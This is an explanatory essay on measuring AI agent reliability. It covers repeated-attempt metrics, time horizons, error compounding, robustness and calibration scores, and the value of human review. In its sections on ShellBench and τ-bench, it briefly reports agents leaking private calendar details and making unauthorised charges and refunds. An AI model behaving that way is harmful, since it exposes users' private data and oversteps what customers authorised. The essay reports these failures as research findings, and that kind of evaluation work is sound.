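*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant, replying to a clinic and checking freight charges. The tasks are based on more than ten million real requests to personal AI assistants, and each comes with a folder of typically nearly 200 files, some of which are out of date or contradict each other. Twelve models ran in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task for every combination. One model could not run in one of the harnesses, which left 53,100 attempts, all made in November 2026. Koc belongs to the OpenClaw Foundation, whose harness is one of the five, but that has little bearing on how consistent the results are across attempts.

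GPT-6 Astra had the highest average. It passed 62.5% of single attempts, succeeded at least once in three tries 75.1% of the time, and succeeded on all three 48.8% of the time. From these figures we can calculate how often it succeeded exactly once or exactly twice. The right-hand column shows the results expected if every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success.

| Successes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | Equal, independent chances |
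|---|---|---|
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |

Nearly three-quarters of Astra's groups of three attempts were unanimous, meaning that all three succeeded or all three failed. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, mixed results would have been the most common outcome, and 94.7% of the groups would have included at least one success. About two-thirds of Astra's failed attempts were in groups where all three failed. Most of its failures therefore look like limits of breadth, meaning tasks it can't do under those conditions, and a minority look like chance.

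However, some unanimous failures are bad luck, since a task with a true success probability of 20% fails three times in a row about half the time. The average spread between tasks is less sensitive to this luck. The published figures imply a pass^2 of about 53.7%, which gives a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points for Astra's success probabilities. The standard deviation would be zero if every task had the same probability and 48 points if every task always passed or always failed, so Astra's results are much closer to the second case. The figures pool all harnesses and effort levels, and differences between these account for part of the spread.

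Averaged over all models and harnesses, 44.4% of single attempts succeeded. At least one of three attempts succeeded on 61.2% of tasks, and all three succeeded (pass^3) on 28.2%. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would have been 82.8% and 8.8%, so repeated failures are not unique to Astra. But models differ in how often they repeat a success. Dividing pass^3 by the single-attempt rate gives the chance that, if one attempt succeeded, the other two did too.

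| | Single attempts | Three in three | Other two succeed, given one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

Muse Wonder Full and Claude Opus 5.5 nearly tie on single attempts, but Opus is more likely to repeat a success. Luna passes fewer single attempts than DeepSeek V4 Pro, yet passes all three attempts at a task slightly more often. The same reversal can occur when one model runs in different harnesses. Claude Fable 5.2 passed more single attempts in the Claude Code harness than in the Pi harness (63.0% to 61.0%) but passed all three less often (44.7% to 48.3%). With only 100 tasks, gaps of a few points could easily change on a new set. Even so, these results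 show that an evaluator can't work out consistency from the average pass rate alone.

### When a repeated failure isn't an inability

In one ShellBench task, the user asks for a restaurant that suits four people with different diets, budgets and journeys. A saved web page lists one candidate as open that evening, but a later email confirms that a private party has booked it. The user also asks the agent to name the files that settled budget and timing. Across 531 attempts, the models chose the right restaurant 522 times but passed only 152 times. In 331 attempts, they failed solely because they didn't name the files.

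Those agents could clearly solve the main problem, and they could probably have named the files too, since listing what one has just read takes little skill. Koc and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol failed in this way on eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. A consistent failure can therefore come from a habit that the model and harness produce together, and changing the instructions might remove it. The requirement was still fair, because users would need the file names to check the reasoning.

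Grading rules thus affect how broad a model appears. When the researchers rescored the same work without the criteria about naming sources and rejecting stale information, Astra's average rose from 62.5% to 74.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 21.1% to 44.6%. Under the full rules, an attempt must meet every criterion, typically seven or eight, so a model that keeps making the same mistake can fail many tasks.

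The grader also makes mistakes. For 90 of the 100 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol grades the work against each criterion. When it graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Such random verdicts split groups of three that deserved the same result, so the agents may be more consistent than their scores suggest. Systematic mistakes instead make good work fail every time. In a sample of individual criteria, human annotators disagreed with 16 of the 80 fails and 12 of the 198 passes. Some apparent limits of breadth may therefore come from strict or mistaken grading.

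### Failures on simple questions

Simple tasks are a better test of reliability than hard ones, because a strong model should get all of them right. But benchmarks of simple tasks often contain too many errors to measure this. If 5% of the answers in the marking scheme are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%, and developers may move on to harder tests without learning whether the remaining errors were the model's.

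In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up 15 existing benchmarks so that faulty questions would not count as model errors. They inspected questions that models had got wrong, corrected marking mistakes and removed ambiguous questions. The leading models of the time still made errors on the corrected sets, including in primary-school arithmetic. When asked which of two events in a passage happened second, several models regularly named the one that happened first.

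On the original GSM8K arithmetic problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Llama 405B made 45 errors each. In a follow-up that used a version with the faulty questions corrected, Claude made 2 errors and Llama made 17, so a Llama user would have met a wrong answer about eight times as often. These models are now old, and the result mainly shows that a benchmark needs to have fewer errors than the models it measures.

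*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's newest test of this kind, also requires repeated success. It has 544 prompts in 20 categories, some with text alone and some with images. One prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four, with each family developed from one seed question. A seed had to be simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

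The test reports results by family, meaning a group of related variants. Family pass@4 gives credit for any success within a family, while family pass^4 requires consistent success across repeated attempts and variants. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap.

The best five of 18 models answered 96–98% of single attempts correctly. All five had a family pass@4 of 100%, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The model with the widest gap got at least one answer right in almost every family but was consistent in fewer than one in five.

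Part of the gap arises because four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, will all be right only 88.5% of the time. A family score in the eighties therefore expresses the same small error rate in a form closer to everyday use, where people ask many simple questions and expect every answer to be right. It doesn't reveal a new weakness. At a 3% error rate, someone who asks 20 questions a day would get at least one wrong answer on nearly half of all days ($1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$).

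The family measure also combines consistency with robustness when a variant changes only the wording, or with a small amount of transfer when it also changes the answer. A model that fails one variant every time and a model that fails all four occasionally could get similar family scores. Researchers at Princeton have proposed a wider set of reliability metrics that separates several of these aspects.

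Selection also affects the results. Failure on a prompt had to be shocking, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Models will therefore fail more often on these questions than on simple questions in general. According to the same announcement, leading models had made significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

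Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. A likely explanation is that a model reasoning about text can reread the question and check its working, but a model that has misread a picture will reason carefully from the wrong facts. If so, more computation can make a model reliable at counting letters in a sentence without making it reliable at counting mugs in a photograph.

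### How errors compound over a long task

A long task resembles a series of short ones that must all succeed. If each of its $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $q$, and one mistake ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability $q^n$. This is the formula for pass^k with steps in place of attempts. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 69-step task 50% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

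Small improvements on each step also compound. Halving the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of task that the agent completes half the time, from about 69 steps to about 138. On a benchmark of single steps, accuracy would rise only from 99% to 99.5%.

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so researchers often use the time that a skilled person needs as the measure of length. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of that time. Its probability of finishing a task of length $t$ then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length $T_{50}$, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

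$$p(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

$T_{50}$ is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. To find the length for any other success rate $s$, set $p(t) = s$ and solve:

$$T_s = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln 2}$$

*Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, proposes a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing per unit of task time. The task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time is then $0.2231/0.6931 = 0.32$ times the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, 90% at about 9 minutes and 99% at 52 seconds. The model also links reliability over repeated attempts to reliability on long tasks, because it makes completing a 20-minute task three times in a row exactly as likely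 as completing a one-hour task once.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Ord developed the model to explain results from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a few seconds to many hours. They estimated how long each task takes a skilled person, had AI agents attempt them, and fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which that rate is 80%.

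The horizon is based on how long tasks take people. An agent with a four-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person four hours in ten minutes, and the figure doesn't mean that the agent can work unattended for four hours.

METR's curve is logistic, a different shape from Ord's. In slightly rearranged form it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is $4^{-1/\beta}$, so it can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas a constant failure rate allows only 0.32. The table compares METR's estimates for three models on its original set of tasks with what the half-life model would predict from the 50% horizon.

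| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 0.20 | 52 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |

The half-life model predicts the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, fairly closely. It overestimates the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year, by a factor of more than three. Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but a slightly shorter 80% horizon, so which of the two was ahead depended on the success rate a user needed.

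METR attributed the difference to a flatter curve, since Opus 4.5 did relatively well on the longest tasks. With the fitted value of $\beta$, about 0.58, doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by only 1.5. The drawback is that success also rises slowly as tasks become easier. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, because the original set contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The ratio of 0.09 is therefore rough too.

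Predictions for higher success rates depend heavily on the choice of curve. For a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while the logistic curve gives about 7 seconds. Neither figure is very trustworthy, because at such high success rates a few tasks with faulty instructions or marking could account for most of the failures, as they did in GSM8K.

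### Why an 80% horizon isn't 80% reliability

The curve describes average success over many tasks of about the same length. An agent with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes might always complete four out of five 27-minute tasks and never complete the fifth, rather than having an 80% chance on each. If a company needs one particular task done every day, the agent's probability of success on that task could be 100% or zero.

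ShellBench's results come from other tasks and later models, but they make it likely that an agent with an 80% success rate is closer to always succeeding on some tasks and always failing on others than to having an 80% chance on each. An evaluator could check by publishing pass^k for the tasks near the horizon. Pass^8 will be about 17% if the agent has an 80% chance on every task, and 80% if it always succeeds on four-fifths of them and always fails on the rest.

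Differences between tasks can also make the curve flatter than a half-life model predicts, even if the model is right about each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate falls to 80% on tasks of about 7 minutes and to 50% on tasks of about 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. The failure rate is constant within each group, but most attempts at tasks with the shorter half-life fail early. Successes on longer tasks therefore come almost entirely from the group with the longer half-life, and the average success rate declines more and more slowly.

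A low ratio is therefore weak evidence about how an agent behaves during a single task. Opus 4.5 may have become less likely to fail as it got further into a task, perhaps because the main risk was misunderstanding the request. Or it may have been good at some kinds of work and bad at others. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run the same tasks repeatedly and record when each attempt went wrong.

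### Recovery from errors

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who has long doubted that language models can reach human-level intelligence, has used the formula $q^n$ to argue that their long outputs must eventually go wrong. The formula is correct if any single mistake ruins the output. But people make mistakes throughout long projects and still finish them, because they notice and correct most of them.

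Suppose an agent makes an error on a step with probability $e$ and then corrects it with probability $r$ before it does any damage. The probability of finishing becomes

$$p = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

An agent that makes an error on 2% of steps and corrects none of them completes a 50-step task 36% of the time. If it corrects half its errors, it completes the task 61% of the time, and if it corrects nine in ten, 90% of the time. Its accuracy on individual steps is the same in all three cases. Only uncorrected errors compound, so extrapolating from single-step accuracy can badly underestimate success on long tasks.

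Checks between stages work in a similar way. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of five stages will complete all five 33% of the time. If a test catches each failure and the agent can retry that stage once, its chance per stage rises to 96% (the stage's pass@2), and its chance of completing the whole task rises to 82%. This is one reason agents can manage long programming tasks, where they can run the program to see whether it works.

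However, the calculation assumes that a second try is independent of the first. In ShellBench, when one of Astra's attempts failed, at least one of the other two succeeded only about a third of the time. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, that figure would have been 86%. Retrying is much less useful for an agent that fails for the same reason each time, unless the check also identifies what went wrong.

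Ord compared the agents with the people who had attempted METR's tasks and found that human success fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate implies. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the people also differed in skill. Mixing strong and weak performers makes average success fall more slowly with length, just as mixing suitable and unsuitable tasks does.

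An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long series of simple steps, along with the plan and all the necessary facts, so that only the execution could go wrong. Accuracy on each step declined as the series went on. It declined further when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier steps, apparently because the models continued the pattern of mistakes. Models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect. For the others, assuming a constant failure rate was too optimistic.

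How much error recovery helps depends on how many of its errors an agent notices and how many of its steps it can undo. In one ShellBench task, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a suitable appointment, but the agent must not mention the entry in its reply to the clinic. The agent can correct a wrong date while the reply is still a draft, but it can't take back private details it has already sent. Of the ShellBench attempts that met every criterion for correct work, 9.9% still broke a safety criterion of this general kind.

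## Reliability when wording, tools and surroundings change

An agent may succeed ten times out of ten under one set of conditions and still fail when a user words the request differently or a database returns dates in a new format. Evaluators look for such weaknesses by changing the conditions while keeping the task the same.

Early tests of this kind changed only the layout of a prompt. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a question and its answer. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model, differed by 76 percentage points between layouts of the same task. That model is long out of date, but newer models can also be sensitive to text that doesn't change the task, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was when the car-wash question came with longer instructions.

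Agents face more kinds of change than models that only answer questions, because they also depend on tools and data that other people maintain. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) changed the wording, the tools and the data formats separately and measured the effect of each.

### Four properties and two benchmarks

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet suit AI agents. Nobody can list all the conditions an agent will meet, and people disagree about what counts as a failure when an agent gets the right result by an unsafe route.

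They instead measure four properties that recur in safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. Consistency and robustness are the familiar parts of reliability, although an agent that fails every time also counts as consistent. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. They use safety narrowly, to mean that harm is limited when something goes wrong. Predictability and safety go beyond reliability as success on every attempt, because they concern how much warning a failure gives and how much damage it does.

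The current version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study doesn't cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that people find simple but that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run programs. They also attempted 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

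The agents attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also tested the agents with five paraphrases of each task, with faults injected into their tools, and with altered data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

Removing the faulty airline tasks affected reliability as well as accuracy. Calibration improved more than the other reliability measures, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident when a mistaken answer key marks it wrong.

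### Consistency, including consistent failure

To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues first score each task separately. If an agent succeeds on a share $s$ of its runs at a task, the task's score is

$$(2s - 1)^2,$$

and outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if the runs split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that succeeds five, four and zero times on three tasks scores $(1 + 0.36 + 1)/3 = 0.79$.

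Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online results page, lists outcome consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks. An agent could score 0.7 if it had mixed results on three tasks in eight, with four runs in five agreeing on half of those tasks and three in five on the other half, and many users would notice that much variation.

These figures replace an earlier set that contained an error. The first version of the study tested 14 models and divided one estimate of variance by another that was too small for five runs. Every task with mixed results got a negative score, which the formula then raised to zero, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored the same as one that succeeded in three. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, but that range comes from the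 first version and isn't comparable with the current scores.

Even the corrected formula gives scores somewhat higher than an agent's true consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score zero, but some groups of five runs will be lopsided by chance, which raises its average score to 0.2. In general, using five runs raises the score by a fifth of the distance between the true score and 1, so an observed 0.83 corresponds to a true value of about 0.79. According to Princeton University, the score is meant to describe the observed runs, not to predict further ones. The bias matters little when all agents have five runs, but it would distort a comparison with a study that used three or twenty.

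An agent that fails every task every time has a perfect outcome consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to separate consistency from ability, but a buyer can't tell from it whether an agent repeats its successes. The least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded on 16.7% of tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80. In Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, the two agents with the highest overall consistency had accuracies of 34.7% and 20.0%. Pass^k avoids the problem because it gives no credit for repeated failure.

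A fault in the harness can also make an agent look consistent. While checking GAIA, the researchers found that the agent had failed every spreadsheet task because the harness lacked a software component. Under the formula, each of those tasks would have scored 1 for consistency.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs vary more. This may be right, but smaller models also fail more tasks every time, which raises their consistency scores. Comparing models only on tasks that both sometimes solve would help separate the two explanations.

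The study also measures whether an agent takes the same steps from run to run. Suppose an agent searches, reads and calculates in one run, and reads, searches and calculates in the next. The score for the mix of actions is 1, because both runs contain the same actions. The score for order is 0.33, because it takes two changes to turn one three-step sequence into the other. Agents generally chose similar actions in each run but varied the order. This makes their work harder to audit, though it may do no harm if every order leads to the right result. The study also measures variation in time and cost, which was especially large on GAIA.

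All these measurements depend on temperature, the setting that controls randomness. The researchers set it to zero where they could, which removes a large source of variation. They warn that agents in real use may be less consistent, because they may be run at a higher temperature, which sometimes produces better work. Reasoning models don't let users change the setting, so the researchers ran those models at their providers' defaults. Since more of the newer models are reasoning models, the study may have given older ones an advantage and understated how much consistency has improved.

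### Robustness as a ratio

Prompt robustness compares accuracy before and after rewording:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with paraphrases}}{\text{accuracy with the original wording}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, which is the new accuracy divided by the original. The measures for tool faults and altered formats use the same ratio, and overall robustness is the average of the three scores.

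GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in the style of hurried users, with abbreviations, typing errors and missing capitals. For example, a formal question about the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower became, in one paraphrase, "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?", followed by a request for the most recent census.

The researchers altered the formats by renaming data fields and changing how dates, times and numbers appear. In an airline task, they changed a departure time from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM and a field name from "flight_number" to "flightNumber", without changing which flight the customer needs.

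Most agents coped well with tool faults. Princeton University lists scores of 0.95 or higher for 12 of the 15 agents. Only two scored that high on paraphrases, with scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.96 across the agents. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents can handle real technical failures but remain sensitive to superficial changes of wording.

The fault test may have been much milder than it first appears. Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, most often a timeout or a server error. The paper's description says that the agent may then retry the call up to three times. But in its pseudocode, the surrounding software makes these retries itself, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, and reports a fault to the agent only if all three fail. The agent would then see a fault on just 2.1% of calls:

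$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

If the experiments ran as the pseudocode describes, an agent that makes 20 calls would meet a fault in only about a third of its attempts. Scores near 1 would then show that agents tolerate occasional faults, which is less impressive than tolerating a failure on every fifth call. The researchers note that the format changes cover only some of what happens in practice. For example, the test didn't include a company moving its data to a differently organised database.

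Paraphrases caused larger drops on GAIA than on τ-bench. The study's explanation is that an airline agent on τ-bench has few valid actions, so an agent that slightly misreads a request often still makes the same booking. On GAIA, a slight misreading can start an agent on a different web search, and each later step builds on the wrong result. Robustness in a tightly structured job is therefore weak evidence of robustness in open-ended research.

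Some of the drop could also come from paraphrases that changed the task. The researchers filtered out very short outputs and formatting debris, but this wouldn't catch a change of meaning. In a published example of a stronger style of rewording, a customer's "3 checked bags" became three bags in total. An airline may charge differently for the two, so an agent that books them differently could be right both times. The main results use the hurried-user style, which may preserve meaning better, but people should still check paraphrases before evaluators count a different answer as a failure.

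The ratio is useful for comparing agents of different ability. An agent that falls from 20% to 18% gets the same 0.9 as one that falls from 80% to 72%, because each has lost a tenth of its successes. But the ratio is unstable for weak agents. With 26 tasks, an agent with about 20% accuracy succeeds on around five, and losing one of those successes lowers the ratio to 0.8.

The ratio can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail. Its accuracy stays the same, so its robustness score is a perfect 1, even though the outcome changed on 20 tasks. Averaging over paraphrases also hides the worst wording. If accuracy is 90% with the original and with four paraphrases but 40% with a fifth, the average for the paraphrases is 80% and the ratio is 0.89. Sclar and colleagues measured the spread between the best and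 worst layouts, which would be 50 points here. The average suits a company whose customers use all five paraphrases equally often, but the spread is more relevant if one group of customers always uses the fifth.

### Calibration and discrimination

If an agent can't avoid failing, it can at least warn the user. The study measures how good these warnings are by asking the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. To measure calibration, the researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence. Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ and success rate $\bar{y}_b$. Then

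$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \rvert$$

Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on six tasks and succeeds on three of them, then states 50% on four tasks and succeeds on two. Its confidence is 40 points too high in the first group and matches its success rate in the second. The first group contains 60% of the tasks, so the agent's calibration is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.76$.

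Good calibration doesn't mean that an agent can identify its own failures. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue about which answers are wrong. Discrimination measures this separately:

$$P_{\text{AUROC}} = \frac{\text{success–failure pairs in which the success has higher confidence}}{\text{all success–failure pairs}}$$

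If an agent reports 90% and 60% confidence on two tasks it completes, and 70% and 40% on two it fails, the completed task has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of one success and one failure. Discrimination is therefore 0.75. Random confidence would give about 0.5.

Calibration has improved considerably, and recent Claude models do especially well. Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has hardly changed or become worse. Princeton University lists discrimination scores between 0.54 and 0.75 across both benchmarks. The most accurate agent, which succeeded on 80.0% of tasks, tied for the lowest score, so its confidence identified its mistakes only slightly better than chance.

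The paper isn't entirely consistent about τ-bench. Its main text reports progress, but notes on two of its charts describe severe overconfidence in all agents and mostly uninformative confidence scores. GPT-5.5's τ-bench scores of 0.89 for calibration and 0.72 for discrimination fit the main text better.

The researchers asked for confidence in this way because it is cheap and works with any commercial model. Methods that inspect a model's internal probabilities might detect more failures, but most users can't see those probabilities. The rating comes after the work is finished, which is early enough for someone deciding whether to use a research answer but too late to stop a refund the agent has already issued.

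### Violations and their severity

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the consequences are:

$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If an agent breaks rules on 10 of 100 tasks, with eight low-severity violations and two high ones, the average severity is $(8 \times 0.25 + 2 \times 1)/10 = 0.4$. Its safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, or $1 - 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.96$.

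The rules in τ-bench include verifying a customer's identity and making only the changes the customer has authorised. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters, such as an agent causing catastrophic harm 1% of the time. But the safety score is also an average and has the same weakness. An agent with 16 low-severity violations and no serious ones scores 0.96, the same as the agent above with two serious violations. To tell them apart, a buyer would need the number of violations at each severity level, which the paper also charts for τ-bench.

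GPT-4o assigns the severity ratings, so its mistakes affect the score. The formula that converts ratings to weights is also lenient. It counts ratings from 6 to 8 as medium severity, although GPT-4o's instructions describe them as high severity and give the exposure of personal data as an example.

### How much reliability has improved

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues found that this score improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton University also reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

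The table compares two OpenAI models released four months apart, using results from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to altered formats | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to paraphrases | 0.87 | 1.00 |
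| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Safety | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.5 is clearly better at handling paraphrases and judging its own work, but outcome consistency improved only slightly and safety didn't improve. With 26 tasks, each task is worth 3.8 percentage points of accuracy, so small differences in this table may be due to chance. GPT-5.5 was also less reliable on GAIA, the more open-ended benchmark. Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model gives it an overall reliability of 0.79 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. Its consistency on GAIA was 0.61.

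Accuracy and overall reliability are measured on different scales, so comparing how fast they rise can mislead. The 15 agents' accuracies range from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87, because even an agent that fails most tasks gets substantial credit for consistency and robustness. The lowest score already leaves little room for improvement, so any gain looks small. On τ-bench, reliability lagged only a little when measured by the shortfall from a perfect score, which fell by 48% for accuracy and 41% for reliability from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. GAIA provides stronger evidence of a lag, because newer models became more accurate there without becoming noticeably more reliable.

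A different feature of the overall score makes progress look better than it was: the predictability component rises with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at telling which tasks it has failed. This component is the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence (from 0 to 1) and outcome (0 or 1). An agent with accuracy $a$ that always states $a$ as its confidence would score $1 - a(1-a)$, which is 0.76 at GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.84 at GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.2 scored 0.69 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.84, so higher accuracy alone would account for about half of the gain.

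Outcome consistency, which users would probably notice most, makes up only a ninth of the overall score, because it is one of three equal parts of consistency, which is one of three equal parts of the total. Different weights could produce a different trend from the same runs. The separate measures are therefore better evidence than the total. On those measures, calibration has improved more than outcome consistency or the ability to identify failures.

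The results also come from a single harness per benchmark. A better harness might retry failed calls, check the agent's work or follow a fixed plan, which could change the agent's reliability. On *HAL*, a Princeton University leaderboard run by the same group, changing the harness had a large effect on accuracy, though this result did not measure reliability. Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better on the research benchmark CORE-Bench with Claude Code than with the group's own harness that, after also correcting some grading errors, the group declared the benchmark solved.

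### Reliability with and without a human check

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues call it augmentation when a person does this and automation when nobody does. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable for automation. In their view, this is why programmers widely use coding assistants that make mistakes.

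An unreliable agent can still save enough time to be worthwhile. Suppose a task takes a person 20 minutes and checking the agent's work takes five. If the person always spots a failure and then redoes the task, the expected time with an agent that succeeds 90% of the time is $5 + 0.1 \times 20 = 7$ minutes. With a 50% success rate it is 15 minutes, which still saves five. The agent saves time if its success probability is greater than the checking time divided by the time the task takes, which is 25% here, so no agent would save time on work that takes as long to check as to do.

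Real reviewers miss some errors. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ and a reviewer catches a share $d$ of its failures, the probability that a failure gets through is

$$(1-p)(1-d).$$

If an agent is 90% reliable and a reviewer catches 90% of its failures, errors remain on 1% of tasks, the same as for an unchecked agent that is 99% reliable. To match an unchecked agent that is 99.9% reliable, the reviewer would have to catch 99% of the failures. This is hard if the errors look plausible or if a long run of good work has made the reviewer less careful. The same researchers point out that few studies have measured how well people and agents work together over many steps, so the share of failures a reviewer catches, $d$, is mostly unknown.

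A reviewer who can check only some of the work needs an agent whose confidence discriminates well between successes and failures. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 tasks and a person checks the 50 answers with the lowest confidence. If confidence is unrelated to success, those 50 will contain about ten of the failures. If every failure has lower confidence than every success, they will contain all 20. Calibration alone isn't enough to help the reviewer choose which answers to check, because this agent would be calibrated even if it gave every answer 80% confidence.

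When an agent's work goes unchecked, its success rate determines how many errors reach customers. At 1,000 requests a day, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time makes 100 mistakes daily. Rabanser and colleagues think high-stakes autonomous work needs success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%, or between one mistake a day and one every 100 days at that volume. These thresholds are their judgement, and the right figure depends on how serious a mistake would be, since a wrong payment matters much more than a wrong film recommendation.

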